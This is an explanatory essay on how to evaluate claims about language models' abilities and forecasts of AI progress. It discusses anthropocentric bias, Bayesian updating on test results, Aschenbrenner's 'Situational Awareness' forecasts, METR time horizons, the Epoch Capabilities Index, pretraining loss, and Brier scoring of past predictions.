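Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule he calls Evidentialism. Under this rule, nobody should endorse an explanation unless the evidence favours it over both more and less sophisticated alternatives. The claim that a model is only matching patterns therefore needs support, just as the claim that it understands does.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that researchers often ask whether a good score overstates a language model's ability but hardly ever whether a bad score understates it. They suspect a human-centred bias, which means judging models by human standards without a good reason.

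One form of this bias is to assume that a failure always means the ability is missing. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

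Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. The model had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone putting glow sticks in jars, who needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks".

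Another form of the bias is to dismiss any method that differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model that adds numbers by a general procedure no person uses would still be able to add, whereas a model with a huge table of memorised sums would not, because it would fail on new ones. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for defining abilities in human terms while also exaggerating how good humans are at them. Ullman came close to this by mistakenly assuming that people would have no trouble with altered stories.

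The human standard is part of any claim about a child's level. If eight-year-olds pass a test and a model fails it under the same conditions, the model is below them on that test, even if the conditions suit children better. In that case, though, it would be biased to infer that the model lacks the ability.

An equal burden of proof can also be abused, because a model's defenders can blame any failure on a hidden obstacle. They should have to name the obstacle and show that removing it raises the score, as Lampinen did. Some denials are much broader than others. One careful experiment can show that a particular version of a model failed a particular test, but not that language models can't do the task, because that claim covers every model and every way of asking.

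### What a mistake would cost

The philosopher Richard Rudner wrote in 1953 that how sure we must be of a hypothesis "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". Halina quotes him in *The role of values in animal cognition research* and observes that discussions of evidence often ignore this, particularly in animal psychology. In *Animal cognition and human values*, Birch (2018) argues that when scientists who advise on animal welfare must decide whether to say that an animal feels pain, their burden of proof should reflect the moral consequences of error. He tentatively suggests that they choose whatever is expected to produce the most welfare.

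The same reasoning works for decisions about AI. Let p be the probability that a model has some ability. Acting as though it does will cost F if it doesn't, and failing to act will cost M if it does. The expected costs are (1 − p)F for acting and pM for not acting, so acting is better when

p > F / (F + M)

A safety team might be deciding whether to add safeguards in case a model can track people's beliefs well enough to deceive them. If leaving out needed safeguards would do 20 times as much harm as adding unnecessary ones, the team should add them once the probability that the model has this ability is above 1/21, or about 5%. A company might want to advertise its chatbot as reasoning like a ten-year-old. If a false advertisement would do nine times as much harm as withholding a true one, the company should wait until the probability that the claim is true is above 90%. A probability of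 50% would therefore justify the safeguards but not the advertisement.

This approach has two weaknesses. Whoever decides how much harm a mistake would do can get the answer they want, and a company may count only the harm to itself and not to the parents who believe it. People may also quote a precaution as a finding, since "We are planning as though the model can deceive people" easily becomes "the safety team found that it can". A report should therefore give the probability separately from the decision.

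### The dispute over human-level intelligence

In early February 2026 *Nature* published a Comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego answered yes. They wrote that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that no single test is definitive but argue that "evidence accumulates".

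They sort the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson explains in the university's account. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. The second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. They held that the best models had already reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would set a higher standard for machines than for people.

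The replies mostly disputed what such results can prove. For example, Johnson mentions a Turing test, in which judges chat by text and guess whether the other party is human. The judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer that programs have passed such tests by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. They want evidence of flexible, reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, and argue that the same output can come from very different processes. In one study they cite, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but stayed confident when the evidence was thin and people hesitated.

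They also make some factual claims that can be checked again on each new model. One of these, that models struggle with long tasks, is already out of date, but their demand for robustness doesn't depend on it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, thinks it matters how the answers were produced. In principle, a gigantic table listing a reply to every possible message could hold a conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple was grown, but not if you know many people have been making convincing imitations. On this view, trusting a person's answer more than a computer's identical answer isn't a bias.

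Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, goes further and says that no performance could settle the question. He holds that computers respond to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence, just as a stage magician can only simulate magic. He treats this as a conceptual point, not a hypothesis to be judged by how well it fits the evidence. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* similarly traces the disagreement to functionalism, which it describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were.

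Even if Feser's argument is right, it doesn't affect claims about test scores, because a perfect simulation of a seven-year-old would score the same as a real one.

Other critics object that the Comment changes its claim partway through. Daniel Story points out at Daily Nous that it starts from the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then calls it human-centred to expect a system to do tasks that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the Comment switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* puts the burden on the Comment's authors to show that "an LLM" is a single thing that could be intelligent at all. For a test score, at least, naming the model's exact version and settings answers this last objection.

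The Comment is right that we shouldn't expect a machine to be infallible or to revolutionise physics when we ask neither of a person. But Maudlin is right that the same answer can be weaker evidence when it comes from a machine. One calculation can account for both points.

### How much a pass should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Suppose that, before any testing, we think there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain ability and an 80% chance that it has only learned answers. On a standard test, a model with the ability passes with probability 0.9 and a model with learned answers passes with probability 0.6. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability is

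(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

The pass raises the probability that the model has the ability only from 20% to 27%, because a model without the ability would probably have passed too. The tester then gives the model altered items, on which learned answers are usually wrong. A model with the ability passes these with probability 0.85, and a model without it passes with probability 0.10.

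| Models remaining | With the ability | With learned answers only | Share with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Passed the standard test | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Passed the altered test too | 153 | 48 | 76% |

The figures are invented, but the lesson applies to real tests. How often a model without the ability would pass matters most, and we can't learn that from the score alone.

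The calculation assumes that the two tests are independent once we know whether a model has the ability. Among models with only learned answers, for example, those that passed the standard test would be no more likely than the rest to pass the altered one. This assumption could easily be wrong, because a model may have passed the standard test after its developers trained it on thousands of variations, which would also help it with the altered items. If 40% of the 480 models passed the altered test instead of 10%, the final figure would fall from 76% to 44%.

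The same assumption matters for the Comment's argument that evidence accumulates. Ten independent passes, each as weak as the standard test, would raise a probability of 20% to about 94%. But if one body of training data helped with all ten tests, the ten passes might provide little more evidence than one.

Maudlin's point concerns the 0.6 chance that a model without the ability would pass the standard test. A child can't have read most of the internet, so perhaps only one child in ten who lacked the ability would pass. If the starting probability is again 20%, a child's pass would raise it to 69%. Requiring a model to pass an extra test isn't a double standard if the aim is to be equally confident about both.

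Failures need the same careful interpretation. If the model passes the standard test and then fails the altered one, the probability that it has the ability falls from 27% to about 6%. But if a confusing answer format makes half of the able models fail, the same result lowers the probability only to 17%. Lampinen's worked examples could make this difference by clarifying the format.

People who start with different probabilities for a claim can still disagree after seeing the same results. Two passes like those in the table would move one person from 5% to 40% and another from 50% to 93%. If the model then passed another independent altered test of the same strength, they would be at 85% and 99%. Someone who starts at zero, as Feser in effect does for genuine intelligence, stays there whatever the model does.

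The safety team's threshold is 5%, so it should have added safeguards before any of these tests. The company shouldn't advertise the claim yet, because 76% is below its threshold. If the model passed one more independent altered test, the probability would rise to 96%, which is above that threshold.

### What each side should publish

Readers can't do this calculation if researchers publish only the results they like. Mitchell says AI conferences tend to dismiss repeated experiments as "incremental", and people tell her negative results aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. A negative result about an old model may not apply to a new one, but without it nobody can tell whether the new model is better.

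Deniers seldom say what would change their minds, but the statistician William Briggs does. In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, he proposes training a model on nothing beyond school algebra and seeing whether it invents complex numbers or calculus. This is a real test, though a reader replied that many algebra textbooks already introduce complex numbers. It would be a bad test of whether a model has reached a child's level, because hardly any child who had learned only algebra would invent calculus.

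Someone who claims that a model has reached a child's level should publish at least:

- the claim in testable form, with the exact model version, the settings and the result that would refute it
- children's answers to the same items, and the conditions in which they gave them
- the model's and the children's scores on both original and altered items
- results on control items that a model could pass only by a shortcut
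- the wrong answers as well as the totals
- every prompt tried and the number of runs, including the unsuccessful ones
- enough detail for someone else to write new items and repeat the test.

A claimant who also predicts when the next level will come needs evidence about the rate of improvement.

Someone who claims that a model falls short of a child should publish at least:

- the same details of the claim, the model, the children, the prompts and the errors, with the date of the test
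- evidence that children of that age really do pass, preferably from more than one study
- the model's results with other wordings and answer formats, and with room to write out its reasoning
- control items showing that it could read the material and follow the instructions
- for a claim that it only learned the answers, a prediction of which new items it will get wrong
- a conclusion limited to the versions and conditions tested, unless there is evidence for a wider one.

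## Judging a forecast of rapid improvement

A forecast that the next model will move up a level is a claim about how fast models improve. The best-known forecast that uses school stages comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who put GPT-3 at elementary-school level. He wrote in June 2024 that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

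### From preschooler to expert in eight years

His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. GPT-2, from 2019, was roughly at the level of a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, was roughly a smart high-schooler.
2. The computing power used to train leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)
3. Better algorithms add about another half an order of magnitude a year.
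4. Developers can gain still more by removing practical limits, for instance by letting a model use tools or write out its reasoning. Aschenbrenner calls this "unhobbling".
5. Models improve reliably with each order of magnitude.
6. So another jump of the same size should follow by the end of 2027, probably to models that outperform people with PhDs.

Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computation, a laboratory that adopts it has ten times the effective compute on the same machines.

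Half an order of magnitude is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Two such gains multiply to a factor of ten each year, so over four years

4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 orders of magnitude, or 10⁴ = 10,000

Aschenbrenner's own best guess is about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, within a range of three to six orders of magnitude. Part of the difference comes from the dates used, since the 4.75 years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 give a factor of about 56,000. He also thought it plausible that spending on computers would exceed the trend.

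The extra order of magnitude matters to his conclusion. He estimates that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4. A further rise of five would be a similar jump, but four would fall below his lowest estimate.

### Whether the inputs will keep growing

The premise about computing power has the best support, because outsiders can estimate how much computation a training run used. Aschenbrenner takes his figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was unusually large for a single year because OpenAI went from a fairly small experiment to using a whole data centre, which a company can do only once.

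The evidence on algorithms is weaker. Researchers found gains of about half an order of magnitude a year in image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some of these gains depend on scale. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, and its advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grows as models get bigger. If much algorithmic progress works this way, slower growth in computing power would also reduce the gains from algorithms that the forecast relies on.

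Training text could also run out. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Aschenbrenner noted that one large collection of web pages contains only about 30 trillion without duplicates. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point. He saw "a very real chance" that a shortage of text would stall progress, though he guessed that the laboratories would find a way around it.

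Removing practical limits clearly helps. On one set of tasks, GPT-4's base model solved 5%, the released version 20%, and a later version with better training and tools nearly 40%. Converting such gains into orders of magnitude to add to the total is much harder, because writing out the steps may help as much as a tenfold increase in computation on a mathematics problem and not at all on a question that needs no steps. To estimate the value of longer reasoning, Aschenbrenner used a result from the board game Hex, in which 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. He acknowledged that he did not know whether language models would follow the same rule.

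### The equal-steps objection

Even if all the inputs grow as he expected, the forecast still has to convert them into ability, and it uses school stages to do so. These stages rank a high-schooler above an elementary-school pupil, and the pupil above a preschooler, but they don't measure how far apart the three are. The equal-steps objection is that "another jump of the same size" therefore has no definite meaning.

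The school stages cover wide age ranges, so they give only a loose estimate of the rate of improvement. Preschoolers are about three to five years old, and elementary-school pupils about six to eleven. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about two orders of magnitude of computation, and it could have covered one year of childhood (from five to six) or eight (from three to eleven). Each order of magnitude therefore corresponds to between six months and four years. At that rate, five more would raise a model from the level of a 16-year-old to that of someone between 18 and 36.

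Aschenbrenner calls the comparison with children "highly imperfect", but he also says AI is developing at roughly three times the pace of a child. That claim wrongly treats years of child development as equal units of ability.

Critics also object that the labels cover only a few skills at the start of the sequence but nearly all of a person's abilities at the end. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler because it wrote a few paragraphs that would have been impressive from a small child, but it couldn't learn to use scissors, make friends or notice what it didn't know, as a preschooler can. The expert-level system at the end of the forecast, however, is supposed to learn and plan like a real researcher. Another objection is that Aschenbrenner can attribute any failure to a practical limit, since he holds that GPT-4's "raw intelligence is (mostly) there". Critics also say it is hard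 to tell what is growing, because he uses "orders of magnitude" for computation, algorithms and ability itself.

The best reply is that a trend in inputs can hold even if the labels are loose. We can count operations, estimate how much computation a new algorithm saves, and compare the gain from a tool with the gain from a larger training run, whether or not GPT-2 resembles a preschooler. The forecast that models will do an AI researcher's work involves no comparison with children, and we could test it against a list of the tasks in that job.

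This reply preserves the input trend, but the labels were also Aschenbrenner's main estimate of how much ability five orders of magnitude more input would add. Without the labels, he needs a measured scale with dated scores for past models.

### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. Because the tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR could put GPT-2 and far better models on one graph. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds it by fitting a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

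P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to item response theory, except that people's working times supply the difficulties. If h is ten hours and b is 0.6, the model succeeds at 50% of ten-hour tasks and about 80% of one-hour tasks.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values:

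| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few that it couldn't do. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if the horizon were 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it were 66. Continuing those two trends for another year gives horizons of about 22 and 700 hours. Fitting a line through all the models would narrow that range, but METR can measure the newest model least well, and that model matters most for a forecast.

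Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts the longest time horizon at about sixteen hours by May 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

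Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard. That is a good reason not to give a model a sixteen-hour job, but it is a weaker objection to the trend. Witkin, another critic, notes in *Against the METR graph* that horizons at 80% success are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. He objects instead that a computer can mark every task in the original set, that no task involves working with anyone else, that mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and that METR timed only a small and unrepresentative group of people. The automatic marking makes a real difference, because according to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

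Data from real work is more direct evidence of how fast models are improving. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Models could complete only much shorter tasks at these companies, and at 80% success, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Benchmark time horizons can therefore support a forecast about self-contained software tasks with checkable answers, but a forecast about whole jobs needs evidence like Naam's, which currently points to slower progress.

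### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers more kinds of ability. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it combines 37 benchmarks into one number. No single benchmark covers every model, because developers keep solving old benchmarks and moving to harder ones. Scores from models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark show how much harder the new one is, and a statistical model then estimates an ability for each system and a difficulty for each benchmark. LEVANTE compares a five-year-old with a ten-year-old in much the same way.

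The index has risen about twice as fast since mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checked other measures for the same change and found none on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers hadn't focused their recent training on working under such limits, so the acceleration may be largest on the kinds of task they train for.

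The equal-steps objection also applies here, in a milder form. In the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends on θ − δ, ability minus difficulty. That chance equals A / (A + D), where A is e^θ and D is e^δ, so ability can be reported as θ or as A without changing the model's predictions. But if a model family's θ goes 1, 2, 3 over three years, its progress looks steady, while its A goes 2.7, 7.4, 20 and seems to accelerate. An index built this way can show that one model is ahead of another, and its makers can use it consistently, but whether its trend is a straight line depends partly on the units they chose.

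A second acceleration is disputed. In November 2026 METR reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the figures). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. If that is right, better models could produce still faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's account.

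The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so about a year later. The same new kind of training may have caused a single speed-up at each company, in which case there is no reason to expect the rate to double again. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies to a related suggestion, that Anthropic's scores jumped once and then returned to their old rate of improvement. He thinks the public models' scores are consistent with this but the unreleased models' scores rule it out. This is a good argument against a single jump, but not against nostalgebraist's explanation, since nostalgebraist also expects Anthropic's faster rate to last.

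### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it to answer questions or solve problems. For each token in a text the model hasn't seen, the tester records p, the probability the model gave that token based on the ones before it. The loss is the average of −ln p, so lower is better.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported models' losses on a sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token (e to the power of minus the loss). OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

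In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for METR and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast.

The figure of seven depends heavily on the earlier rate of improvement, which was uneven. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the loss fell by 0.08, as much as the first line falls in three and a half years. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, so the loss then barely moved for almost three years. Overall, it fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, an average of nearly 0.06 a year. The recent rate is less than three times that average.

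gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the long pause explains the sudden fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research paid off together. OpenAI's own account is similar. It credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, with a smaller part for automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. If gw is right, the fast rate should end when the backlog runs out.

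A forecaster has to choose between these rates. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the rate since February, about a year at the average rate since 2022, and nearly three years at the rate of the first line.

Some of the pause may also be an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more text. For example, a loss of 0.90 on four-character tokens is equivalent to 0.99 on tokens of 4.4 characters. Reporting loss per character or per byte would remove the problem.

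Loss also doesn't capture what developers add after pretraining. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, but its time horizon was about six hours, compared with four minutes for GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness, as does Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which presents Anthropic's own loss curve. The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the Epoch index didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that predicts text better won't necessarily make equally good use of a long chain of reasoning.

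Equal drops in loss do not mean equal gains in ability. Some of the text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. OpenAI expects smaller drops to bring larger gains as the loss nears its limit.

### Why these measures don't give an age

Assigning a mental age requires children's scores, and none of these measures includes any. METR's comparison group is skilled adults. Seven-year-olds would fail nearly all of its tasks, as would most adults who can't program. The Epoch index scores models relative to one another, and its numbers aren't linked to the median child of any age. Pretraining loss measures how well a model assigns probabilities to the next piece of OpenAI's source code, a task no child could sensibly attempt.

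Children's scores on easier material would help assign the models an age for a single ability, but they wouldn't justify an overall age, because the models' abilities are too uneven. Someone could reasonably say that the time horizon on software tasks doubled twice in a year, but not that the model therefore aged from twelve to sixteen.

### Questions to put to a forecast

A forecast is useful if it is clear what it measures, why the trend should continue, what would break the trend, and by when we could show the forecast to be wrong. The table compares Aschenbrenner's forecast with a narrower one from early 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The narrower forecast's median guess was that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of staying below about 15 hours.

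| Question | Another jump like GPT-2 to GPT-4 | A 24-hour time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | School stages, or the ability to do an AI researcher's work | Length of software tasks that a model completes half the time |
| Why should the trend continue? | Spending on computers is growing, and algorithms have improved steadily | Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps faster recently |
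| What would break it? | A shortage of text, or improvements in algorithms that become harder to find | The end of a one-time gain from new training methods |
| By when could it be wrong? | The end of 2027 | The end of 2026 |

The faster growth may be a one-time gain. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that horizons rose faster because companies were rapidly increasing training on tasks with checkable answers, from a low starting point. Once that training uses as much computation as pretraining, it can't keep growing faster than total training computation. The lasting effect would then be to bring the older trend forward by less than a year. A forecaster who expects the faster rate to continue should explain why growth won't return to the older rate.

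A deadline also needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. For the 24-hour forecast, the rule should name the version of METR's task set, because METR changed the tasks in November. It should also specify whether an estimate of 24 hours with an interval from 10 to 80 hours would count. For Aschenbrenner's forecast, someone would have to choose the researcher's tasks and decide how often the model must succeed and how much help it may have.

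Forecasts about a child's level need the same details, including whether the model may use tools and whether the test items must be new, since scores on a familiar test can rise as quickly as BabyVision's did. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2027 a model without tools will match the median eight-year-old on 400 new pattern puzzles, to within two percentage points. If the best model is ten points short on that date, the forecast was wrong, regardless of how much effective compute went into the model.

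## Checking past forecasts and past objections

A forecaster who gave a failed prediction a 55% chance made a smaller mistake than one who was certain of it. To measure the mistake, we need to know the forecast's probability, resolution criterion and date.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

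| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who thinks a model has a 70% chance of passing a test, and says so, can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. If they say 100% to sound confident, they can expect 0.30.

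The score on a single forecast is weak evidence, since an event with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five. An average over many forecasts is better, but only if we allow for how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It recommends comparing forecasters with each other instead.

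### Murati's year and a half

In June 2024, Mira Murati forecast PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" around the end of 2025, but she gave no probability and no test. In a student column, *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, Elliott complained that the interviewer should have asked what PhD-level intelligence meant. Elliott guessed that it meant a higher score on a set of 448 multiple-choice questions. That description fits GPQA, a benchmark of biology, chemistry and physics questions on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 80%.

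If GPQA is the criterion, the forecast came true on time. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 88.4% on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of the questions. But a doctorate certifies research, and by that criterion the forecast did not come true on time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Those agents were newer than any available at Murati's deadline.

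If we assume Murati was 80% confident, the forecast scores 0.04 with the exam as the criterion and 0.64 with the research paper. The exam is the better fit for the words "specific tasks", because a single task is enough. But that wording also makes the forecast very easy to satisfy. GPT-4 could already correct the English in a thesis in June 2024, which is a specific task PhD students do. Murati was right about exam questions, but the forecast was too vague to deserve credit for anything more.

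### Aschenbrenner's forecasts for 2025 to 2027

When Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% on GPQA, Aschenbrenner expected the benchmark to fall "in the next generation or two" of models. He didn't define "fall" or "generation", but the forecast came true by any sensible criterion. GPT-5 is one generation after GPT-4 by OpenAI's numbering, and Dubach reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later reached 94.3%.

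Aschenbrenner (2024) also wrote that machines would outpace college graduates by "2025/26". AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* judges that they have done so in homework and exams. That fits Demetriou and colleagues' reasoning tests, on which ChatGPT 5.0 did better than university students. Outside exams, the answer depends on the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. AGI Friday quotes the forecast as "many college graduates", but a June 2024 copy of the essay omits "many", which makes the forecast harder to satisfy.

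His larger forecasts, that models would do an AI researcher's work and could take jobs as remote workers, run to the end of 2027, so nobody can score them yet. The evidence so far is mixed. In 2024 he listed using a computer among the things models couldn't yet do. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, which tests this, has since risen from about 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human accuracy. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel cites Anthropic's statement that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But in a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel says that GPT-6 still can't do a video editor's job.

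*Situational Awareness* gives two criteria for the 2027 forecast. The first is that the system can automate practically every job that people can do remotely. The second is that it can fully automate "my or my friends' job", meaning an AI researcher's or engineer's. A system that replaced the researchers and engineers but not video editors would meet only the second, so a scorer should choose between the criteria before the deadline.

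Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He gave no probability, so he could claim a good score whether or not this happens. The phrase could mean 20% or 60%. If no such model exists at the end of 2027, the Brier score (squared error, so lower is better) is 0.04 for a forecast of 20% and 0.36 for 60%. If one does exist, the scores are 0.64 and 0.16.

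"Situational Awareness" makes a precise forecast that, if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company will be able to train a model of that level in a minute in 2027. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so this restates the paper's forecast of a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute. Outsiders could check it only if a company published the details of such a run.

A two-year scorecard of the whole essay, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026) and partly written by AI, counts three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. An "on track" grade can't be used in a Brier score, which requires knowing whether the predicted event happened. The scorecard does list in advance the evidence that would change each grade, which few reviewers do.

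The prediction it calls clearly wrong is that open models would fade, but even this verdict depends on the criterion. Aschenbrenner wrote that they would have "a much harder time competing". Stanford HAI reports that on a leaderboard where people vote for the better answer, the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. The gap widened, as he expected, but a 3.3% lead is too small to show that open models have faded.

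### What happened to the objections

In *AI Timelines and National Security* (August 2024), Kannegieter argued that Aschenbrenner had ignored several obstacles. Kannegieter wrote that none of them was "inherently unsolvable", but that solving them would take new tools and more time. We can therefore treat each objection as a forecast that the weakness would last for years, and judge it by the same rule.

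GPT-4 never got above 10% accuracy on multiplication once numbers reached five digits, which Kannegieter took as evidence that models hadn't learned the underlying rules. According to Patel, models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and around October 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. These results don't measure five-digit multiplication without a calculator, and models may still make mistakes there. But the objection has failed as a reason to think that models couldn't do advanced mathematics.

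The best model scored 43% on ARC puzzles in July 2024, and Kannegieter gave the human average as 84%. GPT-5.2 has since beaten the human average on a public set of these puzzles, and it roughly matched that average even when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols. The sets differ, so these results aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, a model that does about as well as the average person no longer supports the claim that these puzzles "stymie" AI. Someone who gave an 80% chance in 2024 that models would still be below people on that public set at the end of 2026 would score 0.64. Stanford HAI now also tracks a successor, ARC-AGI-2. A low score on it might support a new objection, but not the old one.

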